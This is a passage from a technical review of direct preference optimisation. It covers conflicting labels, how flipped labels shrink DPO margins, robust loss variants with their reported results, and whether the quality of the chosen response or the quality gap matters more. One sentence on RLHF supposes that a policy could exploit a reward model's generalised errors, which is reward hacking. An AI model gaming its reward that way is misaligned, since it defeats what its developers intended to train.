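The number of labels per pair could matter a great deal. Opposite labels on the same pair cancel out at equal weights, but OGC-DPO can request a label only for the objective on which the model is furthest from the estimated preference, in which case there is no opposing label. A model may therefore learn something from a conflicting pair under OGC-DPO even if it learns nothing from that pair in SIPO's test.

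How the pairs were selected may also matter. SIPO's sets were not chosen for usefulness, so they may have included many near-ties. OGC-DPO selects pairs that should change the model in a new way, and the model generates the responses itself, so the labels address its current faults.

The definitions are not interchangeable either. Reward models give finely graded scores that almost never tie, so even a trivial difference can create a conflict. Li and colleagues found a conflict rate of 18 per cent in HelpSteer, whereas the rate among OGC-DPO's selections was 58 to 80 per cent. The finer scores probably explain part of this gap, although OGC-DPO's selection rule also favours conflicts.

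Finally, the two studies use different measures of success. Li and colleagues found that removing conflicts raises the front and narrows it. A narrow front hardly matters to a developer who wants one model with equal weights, but it matters a lot to one who wants to offer users a choice, so the same dataset could be better for the first developer and worse for the second.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training one model on three datasets:

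- 2,000 agreeing pairs;
- the same 2,000 pairs plus 2,000 conflicting ones;
- 4,000 agreeing pairs.

Comparing the first two models would show whether adding conflicting pairs helps or hurts, which a developer with a fixed dataset needs to know when deciding whether to keep them. Comparing the last two would show how much it hurts to have conflicting pairs in place of agreeing ones. All three models should train for the same number of steps, and the runs should be repeated at several objective weights and random seeds.

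They could then change one condition at a time: stored or fresh responses, random or active selection, one label per pair or one per objective, and loss weighting, MODPO or RACO. They should report both the height and the width of each front, using ratings from people or from judges not used to choose the data. They could also split the conflicting pairs into those with a clear winner in the weighted sum and those that are nearly tied. If only the near-ties do harm, developers could delete them and keep the rest.

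## What wrong labels do to a DPO model

Even when the objectives agree on a pair, its label can be wrong, for example because an annotator misread an answer or an AI judge favored the longer one. The flip rate, $\eta$, is the share of labels that mark the wrong response as better. Random errors at a low rate do limited harm as long as most similar pairs are labeled correctly. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because collecting more data does not average them out.

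### How far a flip moves the margin

Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer the first of two responses, and random errors then flip 20 per cent of the labels. The share of labels that favour the first response is

$$\tilde p=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that with unlimited data, DPO fits this observed share rather than the true one. The margin therefore settles at $\log(0.74/0.26)=1.05$ instead of $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$, but it keeps its sign, as it does at any flip rate below one half.

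Wrong labels shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. When 20 per cent of labels are flipped, a 60 per cent preference keeps about 60 per cent of its margin (0.41 becomes 0.24), while a 99 per cent preference keeps 29 per cent (4.60 becomes 1.35). No margin can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$, however strong the preference. This happens because random errors average probabilities in the same way as loss weighting. They act like a second objective that always disagrees with the first and has a weight equal to the flip rate $\eta$.

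In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. With 10 or 30 per cent of the pairs flipped, the model moved away from the reference model more slowly, which fits this arithmetic. If flipping shrinks every margin equally, a smaller $\beta$ should compensate, because it allows more movement for the same margin. With 40 per cent of the pairs flipped, however, a smaller $\beta$ did not restore the lost performance.

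Uneven shrinkage may be one reason, and chance is probably another. Random flips multiply each label's average lean towards the truth by $1-2\eta$, while its randomness stays about the same. The number of labels needed for a given level of confidence therefore grows roughly as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 2.8 times as many labels at 20 per cent flips, 6.3 times at 30 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

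### One label per pair

Each pair usually has only one label, so if that label is wrong, no opposing label stops it from pushing the margin ever further in the wrong direction. DPO also gives a wrong label more gradient weight than a correct one once the model ranks the pair correctly. At a margin of 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong label has a weight of 0.88, so one wrong label affects the gradient about as much as seven correct ones.

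Generalisation limits the harm that wrong labels do to DPO. If a network has trained on many pairs in which the accurate summary wins, one wrong label has little effect, because the same parameters serve all the pairs. But repeated passes over the data let the network memorise the wrong labels. With 20 per cent of labels flipped on Reddit summaries, Liang and colleagues found that DPO's win rate with Mistral 7B was 56.8 per cent after one pass and 48.6 after three. With Llama 2 7B it fell from 42.4 to 39.2. Without added flips, the Llama model improved from 49.0 to 53.6 between the first and second passes.

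### Losses that hold the margin down

Conservative DPO, a variant by DPO's own authors, treats every label as right with probability $1-\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal L=-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(z)-\epsilon\log\sigma(-z)$$

With label smoothing, the loss on a pair with one label is lowest at $\sigma(z)=1-\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0.2$, a wrong label can push the margin only as far as $-1.39$. Smoothing limits memorisation but does not undo the shrinkage. When a pair has many labels and their share after flipping is already 0.74, smoothing applies the flips a second time and lowers the target to 0.64, which gives a margin of 0.59.

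IPO, or identity preference optimisation, replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance, $(z-m)^2$, where $m$ is a fixed target that depends on $\beta$. This is Cardinal DPO with the same stated value for every pair. A single label, right or wrong, stops pulling on the margin once the margin reaches that label's target. Averaged over many labels, random flips shrink every margin by the same factor, $1-2\eta$, so a developer can compensate by raising the target. However, a wrong label's pull grows in proportion to the margin's distance from its target, whereas in DPO the pull levels off.

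DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a graded label $q$, an estimate of the chance that the first response is better. It then imagines an adversary who can move $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Because the two possible losses on a pair differ by $z$, the result is the DPO loss for graded labels plus a penalty (except where the adversary would push the probability past 0 or 1):

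$$\mathcal L=-q\log\sigma(z)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-z)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|z|$$

With $q=0.74$ and $\rho=0.1$, the margin drops from 1.05 to 0.41. At the same $\rho$, any pair with $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65 gets a margin of exactly zero. If the label is a plain win or loss, $q$ is 1 or 0, the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues point this out and suggest smoothing such labels first. On the usual kind of preference dataset, DPO-PRO therefore behaves no differently from DPO until the developer supplies an estimate of uncertainty.

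### A loss for a known flip rate

Robust DPO, published by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, tries to recover the original margin. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for a label and $L'$ the loss for its reverse. The method looks for replacement losses $A$ and $A'$ that, averaged over random flips, equal the clean ones:

$$(1-\epsilon)A+\epsilon A'=L,\qquad(1-\epsilon)A'+\epsilon A=L'$$

Solving the two equations gives the loss that Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) restate in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*:

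$$A=\frac{(1-\epsilon)L-\epsilon L'}{1-2\epsilon}=L-\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,z$$

The last step uses $L'=L+z$. With many labels and the correct flip rate of 0.2, the observed share of 0.74 becomes $(0.74-0.2)/0.6=0.9$, and the margin returns to 2.20.

With one label per pair, though, the correction strengthens every update, including those from wrong labels. At $\epsilon=0.2$ it adds 0.33 to each gradient weight, regardless of the margin. Overestimating the error rate is also risky. If the labels contain no errors but the developer assumes that 20 per cent are wrong, a share of 0.9 is corrected to $(0.9-0.2)/0.6=1.17$, which is not a probability, and the margin grows without limit.

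Preference labels alone are not enough to estimate the flip rate. If 74 per cent of labels favour one response, the true preference could be 90 per cent with 20 per cent of labels flipped, or 74 per cent with none flipped. In the summary comparisons by Rafailov and colleagues, humans agreed with one another 65 per cent of the time. That implies a flip rate of about 23 per cent if each pair has one right answer and all disagreement is independent random error, but the rate may be zero if people disagree because their tastes differ.

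### Losses that follow the majority

Wu and colleagues call their method Dr. DPO, for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO". It replaces the average of the losses with

$$\mathcal L=-\beta'\log\mathbb E\big[\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

This multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight proportional to $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$, which gives more weight to pairs whose labels the model already agrees with. At the recommended setting, $\beta'=1$, the new weight exactly offsets DPO's emphasis on disagreement, so right and wrong labels produce gradients of equal size at every margin. If most labels are right, the margin can grow in their favour without limit.

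Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs with low loss, although the paper describes this as optimising against the worst case. In its small example, a well-fitted pair with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of about 2, and a suspect pair with a loss of 1.0 gets almost zero. Worst-case weighting would favour the suspect pair because that raises the total loss. Dr. DPO's weighting is instead optimistic, which is sensible when most high-loss pairs are mislabelled.

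ROPO adds a term to the DPO loss that has a similar effect:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big(-\log\sigma(z)+\alpha\,\sigma(-z)\Big)$$

Minimising the average of $\sigma(-z)$ is the same as maximising the average of $\sigma(z)$, so the added term alone has the same optimum as Dr. DPO at $\beta'=1$. The DPO term keeps the margin finite.

ROPO also cleans the data as it trains. After each round it discards the pairs with the highest losses, usually the top 20 per cent. The added term is meant to make this selection more accurate. Liang and colleagues show that ordinary DPO separates right from wrong labels reliably only when the model is already close to its optimum. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped and the true preference for the better response is 60 per cent, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of the optimal ones. In a test on summaries,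 60 per cent of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, against about 34 per cent of those with the highest DPO losses. ROPO would still discard many pairs whose labels had not been flipped, since these made up the other 40 per cent of its selection.

For the discarded prompts, the model writes new responses, which ROPO labels as worse than the originals. These labels become less reliable as the model improves. In GPT-4 evaluations, the finished ROPO models' summaries beat even the dataset's chosen summaries more than 75 per cent of the time.

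The table compares these losses on the example, using values calculated from their formulas. The first two columns give the margin for a 90 per cent preference with many labels. The last two show how strongly a single label pulls when the model ranks the pair correctly with a margin of 2.

| Loss | Margin, clean labels | Margin, 20% flips | Pull of a right label | Pull of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
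| DPO | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 1.05 | 0.59 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Robust DPO, $\epsilon=0.2$ | No limit | 2.20 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 1.42 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | No limit | No limit | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ROPO, $\alpha=14$ | 4.79 | 3.32 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The DPO-PRO margins are for the case where $q$ equals the observed share, and its pulls are for plain win-or-loss labels. Dr. DPO's pulls leave out a scaling factor that is the same for every pair in a batch.

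### Graded labels and the problem with accurate margins

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses a graded label differently. Let $\hat p$ be the estimated chance, at least one half, that the chosen response is better. Geometric DPO mixes the probabilities of the two responses in proportion to $\hat p$, which simplifies to

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,z\big)$$

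A pair with $\hat p=0.5$ has no influence, and one with $\hat p=0.95$ counts almost fully. The label determines how strongly the pair affects training, but not where its margin stops changing. With the same graded label, conservative DPO stops changing the margin when the model's implied preference probability equals $\hat p$.

Conservative DPO, which stops there, did worse in the experiments, although stopping sounds like the better design. Google's PaLM 2-L supplied graded labels for pairs of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to the cinema, and a smaller PaLM 2 model trained on them. In comparisons with GPT-4's plans, geometric DPO won 72.4 per cent of the time, DPO 66.2 and conservative DPO 35.7. But conservative DPO was the best of the three, on average, at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would rate higher.

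The paper attributes this to the difference between predicting preferences and writing good text. The models wrote their answers by always taking the most probable next token, so a modest, accurate margin may not outweigh the reference model's strong initial tendency, as the first section showed, but an exaggerated one may. Random flips could do harm in the same way, by shrinking margins that were only just large enough. The evidence is weakened by the use of an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. These main experiments also used graded uncertainty with no deliberate flips, so they provide little evidence about outright errors.

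### Experiments with random flips

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to 40 per cent of the pairs, chosen at random. They measured how often the implicit reward was higher for the response labelled as preferred in held-out pairs. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Share of pairs swapped (%) | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
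|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 |
| 10 | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 |
| 20 | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 |
| 30 | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 |
| 40 | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 |

DPO's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points when the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 20 per cent, and by another 6.1 when it rose to 40 per cent, roughly as the estimate of labels needed suggests. Dr. DPO was more accurate throughout, but it fell almost as far overall, by 7.4 points against DPO's 8.4. It already had most of its advantage with no added errors. Conservative DPO did about as well as DPO.

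When GPT-4 compared written answers, however, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4 to 49.0 per cent with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7 to 61.7 per cent. Random errors should not improve a method, so either the win rates vary a lot between runs or the errors happened to counteract some other fault in training.

Liang and colleagues also flipped labels at random, testing two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of an older OpenAI model or, for the summaries, with the chosen responses. Each cell gives the win rate without added flips, then the win rate with 40 per cent of labels flipped.

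| Model and data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | IPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6, 82.7 | 76.3, 58.9 | 87.0, 83.2 | 88.5, 82.9 | 91.1, 87.7 |
| Mistral, Alpaca comparisons | 69.8, 65.8 | 65.1, 62.1 | 68.5, 66.3 | 68.7, 61.7 | 75.4, 74.0 |
| Mistral, summaries | 63.0, 49.6 | 59.4, 49.4 | 62.4, 52.6 | 62.0, 45.2 | 79.0, 75.8 |
| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 60.5, 54.0 | 54.0, 54.2 | 57.8, 55.9 | 59.8, 50.1 | 68.9, 66.7 |
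| Llama 2, Alpaca comparisons | 51.1, 44.7 | 52.2, 48.2 | 49.8, 49.9 | 51.8, 49.6 | 55.9, 54.5 |
| Llama 2, summaries | 56.8, 35.2 | 52.2, 43.0 | 54.8, 46.0 | 54.2, 51.6 | 78.8, 79.2 |

Robust DPO was worse than DPO in all six settings when no labels were deliberately flipped, better in three when 20 per cent were flipped, and better in all six when 40 per cent were flipped. The correction therefore seems worth using only when the developer knows that the flip rate is high.

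ROPO had the best result in every setting and never lost more than 3.4 points. But it also beat DPO by 16 points on Mistral's summaries with no labels flipped. Liang and colleagues attribute this to many errors in the original data, and Wu and colleagues explain Dr. DPO's lead on unaltered data the same way. These leads could also have another explanation, because both methods push margins beyond their true values even when the labels are clean, and ROPO also trains on newly written responses.

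For Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, ROPO's change to the loss raised the win rate from 82.7 to 86.3. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1, and adding the new responses lowered it to 87.7. The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but by these figures the loss change contributed about twice as much as filtering.

### Flipping more than half the labels

Kim and colleagues used a different kind of noise. They took preference probabilities for UltraFeedback from a reward model and mixed each probability p with its opposite, 1 − p, giving the opposite a weight of 30 or 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so the model is trained to prefer the worse response. The table shows win rates for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

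| Method | No noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |

DPO's fall from 43.77 to 26.97 is large because the model learns reversed preferences, not because DPO is unusually fragile. The ranking of the methods matches the margins calculated above. Dr. DPO amplifies the majority, so it ranked first at 30 per cent wrong labels but last at 60 per cent, when most labels were wrong. DPO-PRO learns less from every uncertain pair, which hurt at 30 per cent and helped at 60. The abstract's claim that DPO-PRO consistently improves robustness does not hold for this judge at 30 per cent, the more realistic of the two rates.

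The same group tried DPO-PRO on a public-health problem. ARMMAN, a non-profit, runs a phone service for mothers and can make only a limited number of live calls each week. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a formula for choosing whom to call. GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated results of 9,500 pairs of formulas, ten times per pair, to produce a graded label for each pair.

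*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent noise lowered DPO's win rate from 55.0 to 45.0 per cent but raised DPO-PRO's from 35.3 to 63.9. With Phi-3-mini on the same task, DPO's win rate fell only from 15.4 to 13.8, and its score on reward formulas designed by humans rose from 5,465 to 5,707. The researchers suggest that the original labels were already unreliable and that extra noise kept the model from fitting their quirks. Because some results improved this much with worse labels, we cannot use them to determine which loss handles errors best.

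### Why the reported damage varies so much

Liang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10 percentage points more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30 per cent. In their own experiments, 20 points of noise lowered it by between 1.5 and 14.4 points. Several differences between experiments could explain this range.

The scale of the measure is one. Mistral's win rate fell by 8 points on UltraFeedback and by 13 on summaries, yet the odds of winning fell by a factor of 2.0 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. A model that wins nine times out of ten has less visible room to move. (The clean UltraFeedback figure also comes from another group's published model, so it may reflect other differences in training.)

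Wrong labels hurt summarisation most with both models, and Liang and colleagues suggest that summarising is more objective than open conversation. A flipped label teaches the model something false when one response is clearly better, but changes little when the two are nearly tied. The number of passes over the data and the number of similar pairs also determine whether the model memorises an error or learns the correct preference from the other pairs.

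Errors already in the dataset also weaken the signal. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, the signal is 0.5, compared with 1 for perfect labels. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random then reduces it to 0.3, whereas the same flips would reduce the signal from perfect labels to 0.6. Liang and colleagues cite estimates of 20 to 40 per cent noise in preference data, so experiments that start from "no noise" probably start with a signal below 1.

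None of these experiments trains a reward model on the same flipped labels, so they don't show whether RLHF would be less affected. The usual reward model has the same logistic loss, so with many labels its reward gap would shrink from 2.20 to 1.05, just as DPO's margin does. But DPO then raises the probability of a mislabelled response directly, whereas RLHF scores newly written responses, so an error the reward model has memorised about one response may matter less. An error it has generalised to other responses would matter more, because the policy could learn to exploit it (reward hacking).

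### Errors that follow a pattern

Real labelling mistakes often have causes, although random flips are easier to analyse in theory. For example, GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, as seen earlier in both its summary judgements and its UltraFeedback scores. Shashidhar and colleagues argue that complete reversals are rare in practice and model smaller errors in the scores of individual segments of a response. The errors they model are still random in size and do not depend on what the segment contains.

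An invented dataset shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the longer response is better in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators label all of these correctly. In the other 200, the shorter response is better, but annotators choose the longer one in 150. The overall error rate is 15 per cent. Random flips at that rate would leave the shorter response preferred in 85 per cent of those 200 pairs, but here it is preferred in 25 per cent. If DPO treats the 200 pairs alike, it learns a margin of $-1.10$ for the shorter response over the longer one.

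The corrections do not fix this, and some make it worse. Conservative DPO with $\epsilon=0.15$ shrinks the margin to $-0.73$, which still has the wrong sign. Robust DPO with the true overall error rate moves it to $-1.79$, because it treats some of the 50 correct labels as errors. Dr. DPO at $\beta'=1$ pushes the margin without limit in the direction of the wrong majority. ROPO's filter flags pairs that contradict what the model has learned, which here are the 50 correctly labeled pairs.

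Repeated judgements do not help either if they come from the same judge. Ten answers from GPT-4o-mini measure only how consistent it is. If it misreads an instruction the same way every time, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO removes its penalty even though the label is wrong.

### Correcting the loss or cleaning the data

The experiments give little reason to do more than limit the number of passes over the data when random errors are below about 20 per cent. Extra labels may be better used on new pairs than on checking old ones. A majority vote of three independent labels per pair reduces a 20 per cent flip rate to 10.4 per cent, but single labels on three times as many pairs provide about 1.7 times as much information, by the inverse-square estimate above. This assumes that the new pairs resemble the old ones and ignores the cost of writing the responses. Repeated votes are more useful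 when a developer wants graded labels or needs to find pairs that people disagree on.

Correcting patterned errors requires information that the labels do not contain, such as results from a program that checks answers, or judgments from careful annotators whose habits differ from those of the original ones. An audit is a cheap way to start. If experts relabel 400 randomly chosen pairs and find that 20 per cent were wrong, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is small enough for choosing $\epsilon$ in robust DPO. The developer can then check whether the mistakes cluster on long responses, particular topics or difficult questions. If they do, the developer should relabel those groups before changing the loss.

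## Whether the quality of the chosen response or the gap matters more

A correct label can mark an excellent answer as better than a good one, or a poor answer as better than a terrible one. Researchers disagree about which kind of pair improves a model more. Some think the trained model can be only about as good as the chosen responses, so developers should focus on improving them. Others think the model learns from the gap between the two responses, so a pair of weak responses can improve a stronger model. The answer affects developers' budgets because excellent responses cost more to produce than pairs with a clear gap.

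### What DPO converges to

Pan and colleagues make the case for the chosen response, starting from a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. Fix a prompt, and let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$ and $\pi_l(y)$ the share of rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two independently, $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with frequency $\pi_w(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)$ and loses to it with frequency $\pi_w(y_2)\,\pi_l(y_1)$. The margin settles where $\sigma(z)$ equals the share of labels that favour $y_1$, so $e^z$ is the ratio of these two frequencies:

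$$z=\log\frac{\pi_w(y_1)}{\pi_l(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(y_2)}{\pi_l(y_2)}$$

Setting this equal to the difference between the implicit rewards for every pair of responses gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The independence assumption holds when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. It fails when a judge sorts responses to the same prompt into chosen and rejected, because whether a response is chosen then depends on what it is compared with. Pan and colleagues sort responses this way in their experiments, so the formula applies only roughly to those experiments.

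They conclude from this formula that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. If $\beta=1$ and the reference model writes the rejected responses, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the trained model reproduces $\pi_w$. But developers usually set $\beta$ near 0.1, which raises the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ to about the tenth power, so the trained model no longer reproduces $\pi_w$.

Suppose every response is either good or bad, and the reference model writes good ones half the time. The chosen responses are good 40 per cent of the time and the rejected ones 30 per cent. At $\beta=1$, training on these pairs multiplies the odds of a good response by $\frac{0.4/0.6}{0.3/0.7}=1.56$, which raises the share of good responses from 50 to 61 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies the odds by $1.56^{10}$, or about 83, which raises the share to 99 per cent. Chosen responses that are good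 80 per cent of the time, paired with rejected ones that are good 72 per cent of the time, have the same odds ratio and produce the same model, so in this idealised case the quality of the chosen responses has no effect of its own.

Pan and colleagues also prove a result that fits their conclusion better. If the model in training writes the rejected responses itself and $\beta$ is small, DPO is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. At small $\beta$, every gradient weight is close to one half. Because the model's probabilities always sum to one, the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over its own responses, so the rejected responses add almost nothing to the average update. In their test, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with prompts from UltraFeedback, and 19.0 and 18.7 per cent with prompts from Open Assistant 2, another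 public dataset.

If the trained model replaces $\pi_l$ in the formula, it ends at 41 per cent good responses in the example, which is worse than where it started and close to the 40 per cent among the chosen responses. The chosen responses therefore set a ceiling when the rejected ones come from the model itself. A fixed, weaker source of rejected responses removes that ceiling, at least in theory.

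### Five tiers of quality

To test their view, Pan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, starting from its checkpoint with only supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and 4,603 Open Assistant 2 prompts. A single reward model scored the responses and sorted them into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers.

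The table shows the UltraFeedback results. Each gap is the difference between the tiers' average scores. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for answer length. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 74.3 per cent on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

| Chosen, rejected | Average chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 76.5 |
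| Medium, worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 75.8 |
| High, worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 77.0 |
| Best, worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 77.4 |
| Best, low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 76.9 |
| Best, medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 76.7 |
| Best, high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 76.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the chosen response, because the gap also widened in the first four rows. Comparing "low, worst" with "best, low" largely avoids this bias because the gaps are nearly equal, and the better chosen responses still raised the score by 8.7 points.

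Pan and colleagues report no steady trend when only the rejected response changes. That is true on Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback, scores on both benchmarks in the table and on a third test, of general knowledge, rose with every increase in the gap. The gap therefore probably does have an effect, though a small one.

A further experiment swapped rejected responses between datasets and kept the chosen ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised AlpacaEval 2 by 1.4 points, from 31.6 to 33.0. Widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset added 0.8, from 28.4 to 29.2. When the gap stayed about the same and the chosen responses improved by 2 to 3 points on the reward model's scale, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Per point of reward, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, and a wider gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. Each figure averages three runs,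 but the paper does not report how much the runs varied, so a gain of 0.8 could be due to chance.

The Open Assistant 2 results show that preference training can improve one objective while harming another. All seven combinations of tiers raised AlpacaEval 2 above its starting value, to between 15.2 and 20.9 per cent, but lowered IFEval from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7. The worst result came from pairing low responses with the worst ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone also lowered IFEval, to 71.5, so at least part of the decline came from the chosen responses themselves. The reward model had given each response one overall score, and a high score evidently did not guarantee that a response would teach the model to follow instructions.

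### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the quality gap between two responses can improve a model even when both are worse than its own. They first tested a deliberately trivial objective, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the number to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, with nearly every word in its own heading. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

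This is the extrapolation that the formula predicts. No chosen answer had more than three headings, but answers with more headings were always more likely to be chosen, so the model went past three. The result also shows that learning from the gap can go badly wrong when the property being learned has a sensible maximum.

The main experiment used the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Pan and colleagues. The Tülu 3 team had used large models to build its preference pairs and GPT-4o to score the responses, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced both steps with the rule that a small model writes every chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family writes every rejected one. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

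| Training pairs | Chosen model's own average | Tülu 3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various larger models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the expensive one, even though the models that wrote the chosen responses in the first three datasets were all weaker than Tülu 3 after training. The trained model's lead over the model that wrote its chosen responses was largest on AlpacaEval 2, where Qwen2.5 3B scores 17.8 per cent and the model trained on its responses scored 36.1. This result on Pan and colleagues' main benchmark conflicts with their view that it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses.

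GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 per cent of the Qwen pairs, so about a fifth of the labels may be wrong. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices left the average almost unchanged, at 62.9. This fits the earlier finding that random errors at this rate do limited harm.

Geng and colleagues then paired all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 with one another, which gave 21 datasets. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the model's own, and made little difference after that. Two datasets made the model worse, even though their chosen responses came from Qwen's largest model, with 72 billion parameters. The rejected responses came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one dataset and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. During training, the probabilities of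 both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected responses that were much better than anything it could write.

### Why errors can cancel

A theorem in the same paper explains how two poor teachers can improve a better student. It concerns a much simpler task, classifying points as positive or negative, and a loss without DPO's logistic function. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its cosine with the correct direction. Call this cosine $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ for the teacher that supplies the rejected ones. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, and for a suitable number of steps it improves the student if

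$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle$$

where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three directions that are wrong. The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors reinforces the student's own.

For a student with $\alpha_0=0.8$ and teachers with 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is $0.2\times0.36=0.072$. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the right side is about 0.62 times the cosine between the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors. The student therefore improves if that cosine is below 0.12. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the condition nearly always holds there, but in ten dimensions it would often fail.

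The proof assumes that errors point in unrelated directions. Models from the same family have similar training, so their errors and habits may follow a pattern. A habit that differs between the two teachers does not cancel out.

### When the gap teaches something else

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how easily such a habit can give away the label. If the larger model shows some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a guess based on that feature alone picks the chosen response with probability

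$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If 70 per cent of one model's responses and 20 per cent of the other's have bold headings, the guess is right 75 per cent of the time. More data does not help, because every pair repeats the same difference. In the formula for DPO's optimum, these shares multiply the odds of using headings by 9.3 before the exponent $1/\beta$ is applied. The corresponding factor for quality in the earlier example was 1.56.

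Real pairs contain such differences in length and formatting. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3 0.6B in 82 per cent of cases. For two other pairs of models, Curci and colleagues used a classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems by formatting alone, without length or content. It scored 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

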